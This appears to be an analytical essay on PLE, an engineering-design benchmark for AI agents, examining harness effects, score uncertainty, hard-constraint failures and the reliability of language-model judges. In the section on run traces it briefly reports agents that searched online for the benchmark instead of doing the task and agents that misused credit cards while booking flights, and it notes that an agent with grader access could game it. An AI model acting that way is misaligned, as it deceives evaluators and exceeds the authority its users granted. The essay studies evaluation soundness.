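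Much larger harness effects have been reported elsewhere. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents carry out 89 tasks at a computer's command line. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's blog, draws on that audit. According to a Korean summary of the guide, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), moving an OpenAI model from Codex to a harness called Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by as much as 29.9 points. That is ten times the median difference in PLE.

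The time limit explains most of the gap between harnesses, because the slower harness mostly needed longer to reach the same result. Terminal-Bench gives each task a time budget, and more than half of the failed attempts that Buchanan and colleagues examined had run out of time. In some harnesses the share was about 68%. When they allowed more time, a 20-point gap between harnesses closed for GPT 5.4, and a 30-point gap shrank to five points for GPT 5.4 mini.

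PLE's six-hour limit seldom matters by comparison. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code used about an hour on average. Across all 86 combinations, 23.2% of runs scored zero, but only 4.3% of those (1% of all runs) had run out of time or stopped because of an error such as a crashed harness. The small harness effect in PLE is therefore what one would expect from the audit. It holds for agents with plenty of time, and a company that cut the limit to 30 minutes to save money could see much larger differences between harnesses.

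The harness can also matter more when memory is limited. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and the harness controls what to keep when the window fills up. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness on 169 programming tasks, with a window of only 20,480 tokens. In the first setting, the model received the full conversation in order. In the second, the harness shortened older results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 in the first setting to 72 in the second, with the same model.

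*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how agent systems are built, found both effects in earlier Terminal-Bench results. Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 18.2% of attempts in Terminus-2 and on 7.9% in a harness called Meta-Harness, which also gave the model far more input (a median of 755,000 tokens against 79,400). The survey concludes that changing the harness can shift a model's score by more than 10%.

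How a harness handles a full context window should matter a great deal in PLE, where a folder can hold 200 files. Opus 5.5 scored similarly in seven harnesses, which suggests that all of them now handle this well enough for a strong model.

### What a lead of 2.3 points can show

Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Chance or an unfair comparison could explain some or all of that gap, so it may not mean that Opus 5.5 is better at engineering.

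The comparison favours Opus 5.5 in one respect, because it ran in seven harnesses and GPT-6 Astra ran in one. Taking the highest of seven results tends to select a lucky one. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.8% over its seven harnesses, only half a point above GPT-6 Astra. In Codex, the only harness in which both ran, Opus 5.5 led by one point and cost almost four times as much. Opus 5.5 was also the language model that graded the expert-authored tasks.

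A model's score varies by chance from one pass through the benchmark to the next. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code averaged 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in its three passes. Across all seven harnesses, the standard deviation between passes (a measure of scatter around the average) ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 points. Even the worst pass in Claude Code was above GPT-6 Astra's average. If GPT-6 Astra's scores vary about as much, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code is probably a little better on these 85 tasks. The order of Opus 5.5's harnesses is less certain, because the 0.7-point gap between Claude Code and OpenHands is much smaller than the 2.7-point gap between Claude Code's best and worst passes.

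Scores on single tasks vary far more between runs than the overall average does. Han and colleagues compared the three runs of Opus 5.5 on each task in each harness, which gave 595 sets of three. The best and worst runs in a set differed by 15.4 points on average, and in 105 sets they differed by 30 points or more. The result of a run can depend, for instance, on whether the agent happens to open the right revision of a drawing early on. These differences mostly cancel out over 85 tasks, so the overall averages are steady, but an engineer who gives an agent one job gets no such averaging. A single run on a single PLE task is therefore weak evidence of how good an agent is, and Han and colleagues advise reporting results for individual tasks only as averages over several runs.

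The choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, and repeating the runs does not reduce it. If Mercor's engineers had written 85 other tasks of the same kinds, Opus 5.5's average would have come out differently. How differently depends on how widely scores vary between tasks. A standard deviation of 25 to 30 points would fit what Han and colleagues report about the distribution. Dividing by the square root of 85 gives a standard error of about three points, so the 50.6% average has a margin of five to six points on either side. Mercor prints such margins on its APEX-Agents leaderboard, where they range from 4.7 to 5.1 points either way for the top five models. The PLE paper has none in its tables of scores.

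A comparison of two models is more precise than this margin suggests, because both attempt the same tasks and a hard task lowers both scores. Its precision depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from task to task. For a lead of 2.3 points over 85 tasks to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the standard deviation of that difference would have to be less than about 11 points. Variation between runs alone contributes about seven points, even after averaging three runs for each model. Because variances add, this leaves about eight points for real differences between the models, so GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 would need to have almost the same strengths and weaknesses. That is hard to believe of two models from different companies. GPT-6 Astra could quite easily come first on a fresh set of 85 tasks.

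The true margins are somewhat wider than the ones above because the usual formula treats the tasks as independent. The 44 expert-authored tasks use only 12 folders, so on average between three and four tasks draw on the same documents. If tasks that share a folder have a modest correlation of 0.2, the 44 tasks provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

Opus 5.5 had larger leads of eight points over Opus 5 and almost 16 over Claude Fable 5. Task-to-task variation would have to be implausibly large for chance to explain either lead. The results suggest that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were the two strongest models tested, but not which of them is better. The next three models, Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5, scored within 2.6 points of each other, so their order is also uncertain.

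Errors in the tasks could also change the order of models with similar scores. On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, even though people had reviewed them before release. After the repairs, the ranking of 19 agents stayed roughly the same, but some moved by up to three places.

### Runs outside Google

Almost everything known about how models perform on PLE comes from Google's own tests. That is normal for a benchmark. PyTorchKR cites a study in which 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source.

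Rogge's run on Hugging Face's servers is an exception, and it adds models that Google did not test. Its six open models include Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Inkling-2-Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines. That alone makes the run useful, because the open-weight models at the bottom of Google's table are old. Rogge used harnesses that were not built for a benchmark like PLE.

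Scores from such a run can differ from Google's for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the available computing resources can shift a coding benchmark score by more than the few points that often separate the leaders. Buchanan and colleagues note that the services that run an agent's container also differ in how they enforce memory limits and connect to the network. All models shared one set-up in Google's own tests, so these differences hardly affect the ranking within the paper, but they do affect comparisons with outside runs. Such comparisons also require the same tasks, time limit and language model as judge.

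A low score for an open model is especially hard to interpret without the records of its runs. PyTorchKR describes a small test by Hugging Face in which agents had to analyse measurements of light scattered by graphene, a form of carbon. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 of its 24 attempts. In 11 of those it saved no result file, and in the other two its analysis was wrong. Both kinds of failure lower the score equally, but a better harness might fix the missing files, while a wrong analysis is more likely to need a better model. PLE requires an agent to save an average of three files per task in prescribed formats, so any weak result there could also come from either kind of failure.

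Google's comparison is also becoming dated. It includes Claude Fable 5, but Mercor's APEX-Agents leaderboard already lists Fable 5.1, in third place with 68.6%. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by almost three points on that leaderboard, whereas Fable 5 trailed Opus 5 by almost eight points on PLE. The reversal may come partly from differences between the tests and partly from improvements in Fable 5.1. Only a run of Fable 5.1 on PLE could separate the two effects.

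## Where the designs fail

Across all 86 combinations of model and harness, 23.2% of runs, or about 5,100, scored zero. Han and colleagues found that in 70.4% of these runs, the agent submitted files that earned no credit. Another 25.3% ended without anything the grader could score. In the remaining 4.3%, the agent ran out of time or hit an error, such as a crashed harness or a full context window.

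### Files that earned nothing

Every task had 258 runs, three in each of the 86 combinations, so Han and colleagues' counts can be converted to a failure rate for each way of grading. The objective score in the table is the part of a co-authored task's score that measures how cheap or efficient the design is.

| Grading method | Tasks | Runs | Files delivered but scored zero | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
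| Rubric, with a language model as judge | 44 | 11,352 | 817 | 7% |
| Constraints plus objective score | 37 | 9,546 | 2,020 | 21% |
| Separate graders for site design and MEP coordination | 4 | 1,032 | 726 | 70% |

The four site-design and MEP tasks make up less than 5% of the benchmark but account for a fifth of these failures. Their graders have all-or-nothing rules. In an MEP task such as the equipment hall, one hard clash or one row of cabinets without a supply reduces the score to zero. The two MEP tasks together had 516 runs, so at least 210 of the four tasks' 726 zeros were site designs.

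On the other 81 tasks, a zero means the files were close to worthless. A memo scores zero only if it meets none of its rubric's roughly 21 criteria. A design in the middle group scores zero only if it meets no constraints, because 40% of its score is the share of constraints it meets. An agent that sized one cable wrongly would still earn most of that 40%. Han and colleagues do not describe the files, but many were probably empty, incomplete or in a layout the grader could not read. That would help explain why such zeros were three times as common when a program did the grading. A program that looks for a certain column may miss a subtotal that a language model can find in a badly organised memo. The co-authored tasks also require more files and more difficult formats, which could account for the difference.

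Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, scored zero in only 11 of its 255 runs in Claude Code, and in 75 of 1,785 runs (4.2%) across all seven harnesses. The other 13 models together scored zero in about a quarter of their runs. Llama 4 Maverick never averaged more than 0.7%, so nearly all of its runs must have ended at or near zero. The overall share of runs that scored zero, 23.2%, therefore depends heavily on which weak models Google chose to include.

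Opus 5.5 scored zero on 11 runs in Claude Code, six of them on the two tasks it failed every time. If all 11 had matched its average successful run, its score would have risen from 50.6% to about 52.9%. It lost the other 47 points on work that earned partial credit.

### Meeting 91% of the constraints

Han and colleagues attribute Opus 5.5's lost points mainly to hard constraints, the requirements for safety and feasibility. The grader divides a co-authored task's deliverable into items and scores each separately. When Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code, its items met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. The others received no points for low cost or good performance, which together make up 60% of an item's score.

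Both figures can be true because small chances of failure add up. Suppose an item has nine hard constraints and the agent has a 91% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all nine is 0.91⁹, or about 43%. With ten constraints, it is 39%. In both cases, the agent will produce an unsafe or unworkable design more often than not.

The co-authored tasks have 29.9 constraints on average. If 30 independent constraints each had a 91% chance of being met, all of them would be met only 6% of the time. The actual result is much better, so either an item has far fewer than 30 hard constraints or its failures tend to occur together. The real constraints are not independent, and Han and colleagues do not give the number of hard constraints per item. The 91% also includes soft constraints, so the pass rate for hard constraints alone may be higher or lower.

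Such clustering can have a large effect. For example, an agent might meet 91% of the hard constraints on a set of items that have ten each. It would meet every constraint on 91% of the items if it failed all ten on the rest, but on only 10% of the items if it never failed more than one constraint per item.

At least one hard constraint failed in 58.7% of the items, but these items still met at least about 85% of their constraints on average. Even if they contained every failure in the benchmark's co-authored half, they would miss only about 15% (9 divided by 58.7).

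That count leaves out how serious the failures were. If the limit is 3%, a circuit that loses 3.1% of its voltage fails the same yes-or-no check as one that loses 10%. An engineer might correct one failed item in a few minutes by choosing the next cable size up, but have to redo the ceiling layout to correct another.

Leiphone argues that in engineering, being 91% right can be no better than delivering nothing. In its example, a cable tray runs through a sprinkler pipe, so the engineer has to send the design back, and dozens of pages of correct calculations lose their value. This is fair for a design that will be built immediately, but a draft with such a flaw can still be useful. A reviewer who sees the clash can move the tray and keep most of the calculations, though the draft saves much less work if the reviewer has to check all 30 constraints to find the one that failed.

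The share of complete packages without a hard failure is probably lower than 41.3%, because a package is safe only if all of its items are. Han and colleagues do not report that share, which would be more useful than the 41.3% figure to a firm that wants to use the whole package.

Hard constraints also explain losses only in the co-authored half of the benchmark, because the rubrics for the expert-authored tasks have none. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 missed 46.9% of the credit on the 44 expert-authored tasks and 52.0% on the 41 co-authored ones, so the expert-authored tasks account for about 49% of all the credit it lost. Han and colleagues do not break down the losses on expert-authored tasks by type of criterion. One early mistake can make an agent fail several criteria in these tasks too. In the surety-bond task, an agent that misses a changed pipe length gets that line of the table wrong,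 then the subtotal, and possibly the bond figure.

### What the safe designs saved

The published averages suggest that Opus 5.5's safe designs earned roughly 47% of the points available for cost or performance on the co-authored tasks in Claude Code. The model averaged 48.0% on those tasks. Meeting 91% of the constraints is worth 0.4 × 91, or 36.4 points, which leaves 11.6 points for the objective score. The safe designs, 41.3% of the items, qualified for up to 60 points each, so they could have added at most 24.8 points.

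For a task about cost, an objective score of zero normally corresponds to a plain design that meets the rules without any attempt to save money. A score of 100% corresponds to a calculated lower bound on the cost of any compliant design. If the plain design costs $100,000 and the bound is $80,000, a score of 47% corresponds to a design that costs about $89,500, which is roughly half of the possible saving.

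This estimate has several weaknesses:

- **Four tasks use other graders.** The 48.0% average includes the site-design and MEP tasks, which do not split the score into 40% for constraints and 60% for cost or performance. If Opus 5.5 had scored zero on all four, the estimate would be 68%. If it had scored 100% on them, the estimate would be 24%.
- **Items are not tasks.** The score averages the items within each task and then averages the tasks. If the 91% and 41.3% are averages over all items, tasks with many items have more influence on them than on the score.
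- **The ends of the scale vary.** Some tasks have no plain design for comparison, and in those a safe design earns credit even if it saves little. In others, the lower bound may be cheaper than anything an engineer could actually build, which makes a good design look worse than it is.

Safety is a larger problem for Opus 5.5 than savings, but not by a wide margin. By the same arithmetic, its average on these tasks would rise from 48% to about 68% if every item met all its constraints and the savings stayed at 47%. If the share of safe items stayed the same but each of them reached the lower bound, the average would be about 61%.

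A model can rank above another on PLE while producing fewer safe designs. An agent that always submitted the plain compliant design would score only 40% on the tasks that have one, although all its designs would be safe. Opus 5.5 scored higher with fewer than half of its items safe.

### How one choice affects the next

Engineers cannot deal with constraints one at a time, because a change that satisfies one may break another, as with the cooling pipe in the opening account of the disciplines. PLE's cooling-tower task requires the agent to choose the cooling equipment, pumps and pipes with the lowest total cost over 25 years, including running costs.

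Suppose a 200-metre pipe carries 40 litres of water a second, and the agent reduces its diameter from 200 to 150 millimetres to save $100 a metre, or $20,000 in total. At the same flow, the pressure lost to friction is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth power of the diameter, so it increases about fourfold, from 15 to 62 kilopascals. At 70% efficiency, the pump needs about 2.7 kilowatts more power. If it runs all year and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $2,800 a year, or $70,000 over 25 years before discounting.

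If the agent changes the pipe but keeps the old pump, less water flows and the system removes less heat. The design may fail a hard constraint it met before. A stronger pump solves this but may need a larger motor and a thicker cable, which belong to other parts of the package.

Leiphone describes the difficulty using two terms from engineering optimisation. The feasible region is the set of designs that meet every constraint. It has gaps because manufacturers sell pipes and pumps only in certain sizes. An active constraint is one that the design only just meets, so it prevents any further saving in that direction.

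The cheapest design usually meets several of its constraints with little to spare. A cable that loses 2.9% of its voltage over 50 metres would reach a 3% limit at less than 52 metres. If the agent later adds two metres to route the cable tray around a pipe, the circuit fails, whereas a thicker cable would have stayed within the limit.

The instruction to save money may therefore be one reason so many items fail. Running the same tasks without a cost goal would test this. If agents then met every hard constraint much more often, trying to save money would be what makes their designs exceed the limits. Misread documents or wrong calculations would be the more likely cause if agents still met every constraint only about 41% of the time. Han and colleagues report no such comparison.

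Leiphone argues that better calculation will often not be enough to meet the remaining 9% of constraints, because they depend on each other. The published totals are compatible with this but do not establish it, because a wrong unit or an overlooked clause also makes a design fail, without any link to another constraint.

### Old revisions and outdated results

Leiphone offers a second explanation, that agents lose track of the current state of the design. This is a journalist's interpretation of the PLE results, and nobody has tested it on the benchmark.

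An agent may combine information from different revisions even if it reads every file accurately. For instance, the equipment list may show a machine's new capacity while a calculation report still contains the old one. An agent can also make its own results out of date. If it moves a cable after checking the voltage loss and does not check again, its calculation workbook still describes the old design.

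Leiphone suggests software that records which file and revision each value came from and which results depend on it. If a machine's capacity changed, the software would mark the affected circuits for recalculation and leave the unrelated structural calculations alone. The agent would treat each change as provisional until it passed the relevant checks, and return to the previous version if it failed.

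Leiphone cites as evidence the large differences between runs of the same task, but concedes that Han and colleagues do not attribute them to any one kind of error. The scoring could produce much of this variation without any confusion about revisions. An item with average savings gains about 28 points when it goes from failing one hard constraint to failing none, so a tiny difference between two runs, such as one cable size, can cause a large difference in score.

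Opus 5.5 scored similarly in all seven harnesses (between 44.1% and 49.1% on the co-authored tasks), which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that agents forget earlier steps. But these are general-purpose harnesses, so the comparison provides little evidence about the kind of software that Leiphone has in mind. An agent can also remember every step of its work and still fail to notice that one of its results has become outdated.

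### What records of the runs could settle

Han and colleagues report failures only as totals and describe no individual failed design. To find the causes, researchers would need traces, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and command results. PyTorchKR notes that in Hugging Face's graphene test, the traces, not the scores, showed that most of one model's failures were due to missing files.

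Traces can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks in coding, science, customer service and web use. The researchers used a language model to help read the logs. They found that some agents searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others misused credit cards when booking flights. PLE's ban on internet access prevents such searches, but an agent could still take other shortcuts.

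To test Leiphone's explanation, a researcher would combine the trace with the grader's result for each constraint. The order of events would help to separate the likely causes:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent took a value from a superseded file | Confusion between revisions |
| The agent never opened the document with the requirement | Incomplete search |
| The agent used current values but calculated wrongly | Calculation error |
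| The design met the constraint until a later change | Outdated check |

Some of this evidence should already be in the lists of applied requirements that agents submit with the co-authored tasks. If an agent lists the correct limit but its design exceeds that limit, something other than a missed rule caused the failure. Han and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The amount of material is a practical obstacle. Narayanan's project published logs containing 2.5 billion tokens. Opus 5.5 processed almost seven billion in its PLE runs in Claude Code alone. Researchers would need software to pick out the relevant passages and engineers to judge them.

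Rogge recorded traces when running the six open models on PLE. These traces are useful for finding missing files and misused tools. They may be less useful for understanding linked constraints, which matter most for a model that can already complete nearly all of a design.

Google kept the reasoning setting at its highest. Narayanan reports that more reasoning lowered accuracy in most runs, though this result is from 2025 and may not hold for newer models. Repeating some PLE tasks at a lower setting would show whether the extra reasoning helps agents meet the hard constraints or leads them to make unnecessary changes.

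Another useful experiment would be to give agents a checker during the run. Leiphone proposes checks that an agent can call after each change, with every result tied to a particular version of the design. A sharp rise in the share of safe items would indicate that agents can repair their designs once they know what is wrong. The checker should be separate from PLE's own grader, because an agent with access to the grader could learn to pass it without producing a sound design.

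## How far the grading can be trusted

These failure counts are only as accurate as PLE's graders. Claude Opus 5.5 grades the 44 expert-written tasks, and programs written by another language model do most of the grading for the other 41. Either kind of grader can fail a sound design or pass a bad one.

Opus 5.5 also does a small part of the grading in the co-authored half, where twelve of the graders use it to judge three to six written explanations each. These count as soft constraints. Meeting every constraint earns 40 points out of 100, so six such items in a task with 30 constraints are worth at most 8 points.

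### Other judges on the same work

To test the language-model judge, Han and colleagues had three judges regrade 1,159 of the 1,176 runs that Opus 5.5 made on these 56 tasks in seven harnesses. The other 17 presumably left nothing to judge.

The table compares the second pass by Opus 5.5 with its original verdicts, and the other two judges with that second pass.

| Judge | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Change in score, re-graded tasks | Change in score, all 85 tasks |
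|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, second pass | 98.7% | 0.97 | none | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 0.90 | +3.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.5% | 0.90 | +1.3 points | +0.9 points |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, two judges who each passed 70% of the criteria at random would agree 58% of the time. Agreement of 95.8% is nine tenths of the way from 58% to 100%, which gives a kappa of 0.90.

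An expert-authored task has about 21 criteria, so Opus 5.5 gives inconsistent verdicts on one criterion in every three or four tasks, and another judge's verdict differs from its own on about one criterion per task. The effect on the score depends on the criterion's weight. In the surety-bond memo, the criterion for the corrected subtotal has ten times the weight of one for presentation.

Both of the other judges were more lenient than Opus 5.5, whose overall score would be a point or two higher with either as the judge. Opus 5.5 therefore does not seem to be generous to its own work in absolute terms. Claude Code came first among its harnesses under every judge, and the only change in their order was that Codex and Hermes switched places under Gemini 4 Argon.

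### Does the judge favour its own model?

A strict judge can still distort a ranking if it grades its own model's work less strictly. Han and colleagues checked for this by comparing Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, both in Claude Code, on the 44 expert-authored tasks. When Gemini replaced Opus as judge, Gemini's score rose by 3.6 points and Opus's by 1.3. The researchers call the 2.3-point difference the "combined" self-preference because the experiment cannot separate any bias Opus has toward its own work from any bias Gemini has toward its own. A judge from a third company could help separate the two.

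Leniency alone probably explains little of the gap, although a model that fails more criteria has more to gain from a lenient judge. Opus 5.5 had missed 46.9% of the credit on these tasks, and the new judge raised its score by 1.3 points, about 3% of what it had missed. If Gemini 4 Argon had missed 60%, the same proportion would have added about 1.7 points, less than half of its actual gain. The 2.3-point gap also comes from only 44 tasks, and no margin of error is given.

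A preference of 2.3 points on 44 of the 85 tasks averages out to 1.2 points over the whole benchmark. That is too small to erase Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon, which is 7.4 points in Claude Code. It matters more for GPT-6 Astra, which is 2.3 points behind the best result (that this equals the size of the preference is a coincidence).

Han and colleagues do not report re-grading GPT-6 Astra's runs, so nobody has checked the order of the top two models with another judge. If the whole preference came from Opus 5.5 and put GPT-6 Astra at the same disadvantage as Google's model, a neutral judge would reduce Opus 5.5's lead from 2.3 points to 1.1. In Codex, where Opus 5.5 leads by one point, GPT-6 Astra would move slightly ahead. The true disadvantage could be smaller or larger, since a judge may treat OpenAI's work differently from Google's. To find out, another judge would need to grade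 only 132 runs, three for each expert-authored task.

The experiment also compares models only with other models. If all three judges wrongly accept a memo that cites the wrong drawing sheet, their perfect agreement won't reveal the error. Han and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. They cite tests in medicine and research replication as precedents for grading by a validated language model, but a judge that works well in those fields may not work as well on drainage estimates.

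The risk of a grading error varies between criteria. Any competent model can check whether a memo contains the figure $1,303,717.70, but judging whether an engineer's explanation justifies a change is harder. A modest study would measure the risk. If engineers graded 300 randomly chosen items without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with 95% of those verdicts, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way.

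### One model family in three roles

Besides judging, Claude models built the co-authored tasks and tested their difficulty. Each role could bias the scores, and not all in the same direction.

| Role | Model | Tasks affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Creator | Claude Opus 5 | 41 co-authored | Raises Claude scores |
| Task Solver | Claude Opus 5 | 41 co-authored | Lowers Claude scores, especially for Opus 5 |
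| Judge | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 expert-authored, small parts of 12 others | Raises the score of Opus 5.5 relative to other companies' models |

The Creator influences the grading through the choices it makes where the documents are ambiguous. A project might limit voltage loss to 3% without specifying whether to measure from the nearest distribution board or from the building's incoming supply. Opus 5 would have to choose one reading when it wrote the grader. Another Claude model is probably more likely than GPT-6 Astra to choose the same reading, and to repeat any mistakes Opus 5 made.

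The Solver's influence puts Claude at a disadvantage, because a task could enter the benchmark only if Opus 5 had done badly on it. Some of that disadvantage disappears when Opus 5 tries again, because a low average over three attempts is sometimes bad luck. The selection might also have lowered scores in Hermes in particular, since the Solver worked in that harness, but Opus 5.5 scored 48.0% on the co-authored tasks in both Hermes and Claude Code.

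Separate scores for the two groups of tasks would give some idea of the net effect, but Han and colleagues publish them only for Opus 5.5. If scores dropped less for other companies' models than for Claude models between the expert-authored and co-authored tasks, the Solver's influence would probably be the stronger one. The comparison would be imperfect, because the judge's preference affects scores on the expert-authored tasks.

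Deliberate favouritism is unlikely, since Google has no obvious reason to put a competitor's model at the top of its own benchmark. The concern is accidental bias, and the safeguards against it are only partly independent of Claude. An executable grader applies the same frozen program to every model's files, and its scores do not depend on prose style, but Opus 5 wrote that program. Other agents audited the reference answers, but Han and colleagues do not say which models those agents used. The review by Mercor's engineers is the only check that is certainly independent of Claude.

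### An audit of six physics tests

Errors in a benchmark's questions or grading can be far more common than its builders think. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists, most of them at Yale, audit six well-known tests. The physicists sorted AI models' apparent mistakes into three groups: real mistakes, flawed questions or reference answers, and correct answers that were marked wrong.

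For four of the tests, the audit covered 250 of 502 questions, those that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each question in two of these tests and one in the other two.

| Test | Rejected answers | Flawed question or reference | Grading error | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
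| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was therefore at fault in fewer than 5% of the answers the tests rejected. In one grading error, the program gave GPT-5.6 Sol no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18. One flawed question asked for the energy of a quantum system without stating which of two common conventions to use, although the answers differ by a factor of four.

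The labels involve some judgement. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which went to a third reviewer. In 34 of these disagreements, both reviewers blamed the test and differed only over which part of it was faulty. The other 22 were about whether the model was wrong. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which may have influenced them.

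After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Both scores are averages over four attempts, but the first covers all 202 text-only questions and the second covers only the 116 left after the auditors removed 86 flawed ones. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals full credit on about 96. If nearly all of that credit came from the 116 remaining questions, the original marks alone would give about 82% on them, so removing questions could account for the whole rise.

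The corrected score is somewhat inflated because the auditors looked for flaws only in questions the model had failed, so any question on which it matched a wrong reference answer stayed in. The comparison is fairer for CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, because the auditors reviewed all 50 questions, repairing 29 and dropping one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes, with the same grading method used both times.

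On CritPt, a set of research-level problems with secret reference answers, the auditors had to solve 56 of the 70 problems themselves. Even with the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against their solutions, compared with a published score of 32.3% for the full set. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. They could not trace the individual errors because the official answers and the marks for each problem are private. They also cite separate work by Anthropic, which obtained corrections to 31 CritPt problems and then measured a score of 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

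The published 32.3% came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests, and the company uses newer versions instead. Its *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small model, 65% on CritPt v2.

### What the physics results mean for PLE

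PLE's error rate can't be inferred from the audit. A physics question has one short answer, so if the reference answer is wrong, a correct response loses the whole mark, while a PLE task has dozens of criteria. Different people also built the tests, and an engineer reviewed every co-authored PLE task. But reviewed tasks can still be flawed, as 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks were.

Of the 95 grading errors in physics, 88 came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules. Only seven came from HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, where a language model helps to recognise equivalent answers. PLE's executable graders avoid the risk of a language model favouring its own answers, but like other rule-based graders, they could fail to recognise equivalent answers. They are probably less prone to this than PHYBench, since a program that checks whether a cable loses less than 3% of the voltage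 will accept any cable that does. Errors are more likely when the program reads the file, because an agent might enter a cable size in an unexpected column or model a pipe as a different type of object from the one the program looks for.

An error in a hard constraint affects the score much more than an error in a soft one. In a task with 30 constraints, a correct design loses about 1.3 points if a soft constraint is mistaken. If a hard constraint is mistaken, a design with average savings loses about 30 points, because it then earns nothing for cost or performance.

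Such a mistake can also reverse the order of two models. If the grader misreads a clause, an agent that reads it correctly fails, while one that makes the same mistake passes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warns that flawed benchmarks promote weaker models and penalise better ones in this way.

Other grading errors make scores too high. PyTorchKR gives an example from Hugging Face's graphene test, where agents had to fit a curve to each peak in the measurements and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. A simple script that only read the heights of the peaks got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. It would have earned full marks if the test's developers had not added a check on the fitted values. PLE's long lists of constraints make such shortcuts harder, but a design that meets every hard constraint can still be unsafe if the constraints miss a real danger.

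### Why hard tasks are more likely to be faulty

Selecting tasks that a strong model fails brings in faulty tasks as well as hard ones. Suppose an agent drafts 100 tasks, 10 of them faulty, and the Solver scores low on all 10 and on 30 of the 90 sound tasks. If only the low-scoring tasks go forward, the faulty share rises from 10% to 25% (10 of 40). If an expert then caught and removed half of the faulty tasks, 5 of the remaining 35, or 14%, would still be faulty.

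Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter and included only questions that leading models of the time could not answer. The auditors found flaws in 86 of its 202 text-only physics questions (43%), compared with 13% to 26% of the questions they sampled from the three tests based on existing exercises and exams. The filter may explain part of the difference, but the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are also more specialised and harder to check. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

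PLE's builders revise easy tasks instead of discarding them, and each constraint they add could introduce an error. If every task had 30 constraints, and each constraint had a 1% chance of being wrong independently of the others, about 26% of tasks would contain at least one error. The real error rate is unknown.

Completely broken tasks cannot explain why the best score is so low. Opus 5.5 scored zero in every Claude Code run on only two tasks, and dropping both would raise its average from 50.6% to 51.8%. Faulty individual constraints might explain more, because a hard constraint failed in 58.7% of Opus 5.5's items on the co-authored tasks, and Han and colleagues do not report results for each constraint.

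Newer models also continue to improve on PLE. Gemini 4 Argon scored three times as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 5.5 gained eight points over Opus 5. By contrast, Sous, a co-author of the physics study, notes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original CritPt. Scores on a test with many faulty questions should level off like this once models have solved most of the sound ones. PLE may have such a ceiling, but models have not reached it.

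Models could also plausibly score low on long projects even if the grading had no faults. Sous finds that in research projects, current models still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have established. These problems would matter little in a short physics question, but they could spoil an engineering package with five files that have to agree.

### How to find the faulty tasks

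Google already has 258 runs of each task, which it could use to start looking for flawed constraints. A constraint that every model fails in nearly every run is worth rechecking. A more general method from Stanford AI Lab uses statistics on models' responses to flag suspicious questions, which a language model reviews before human experts do. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked most suspicious were flawed.

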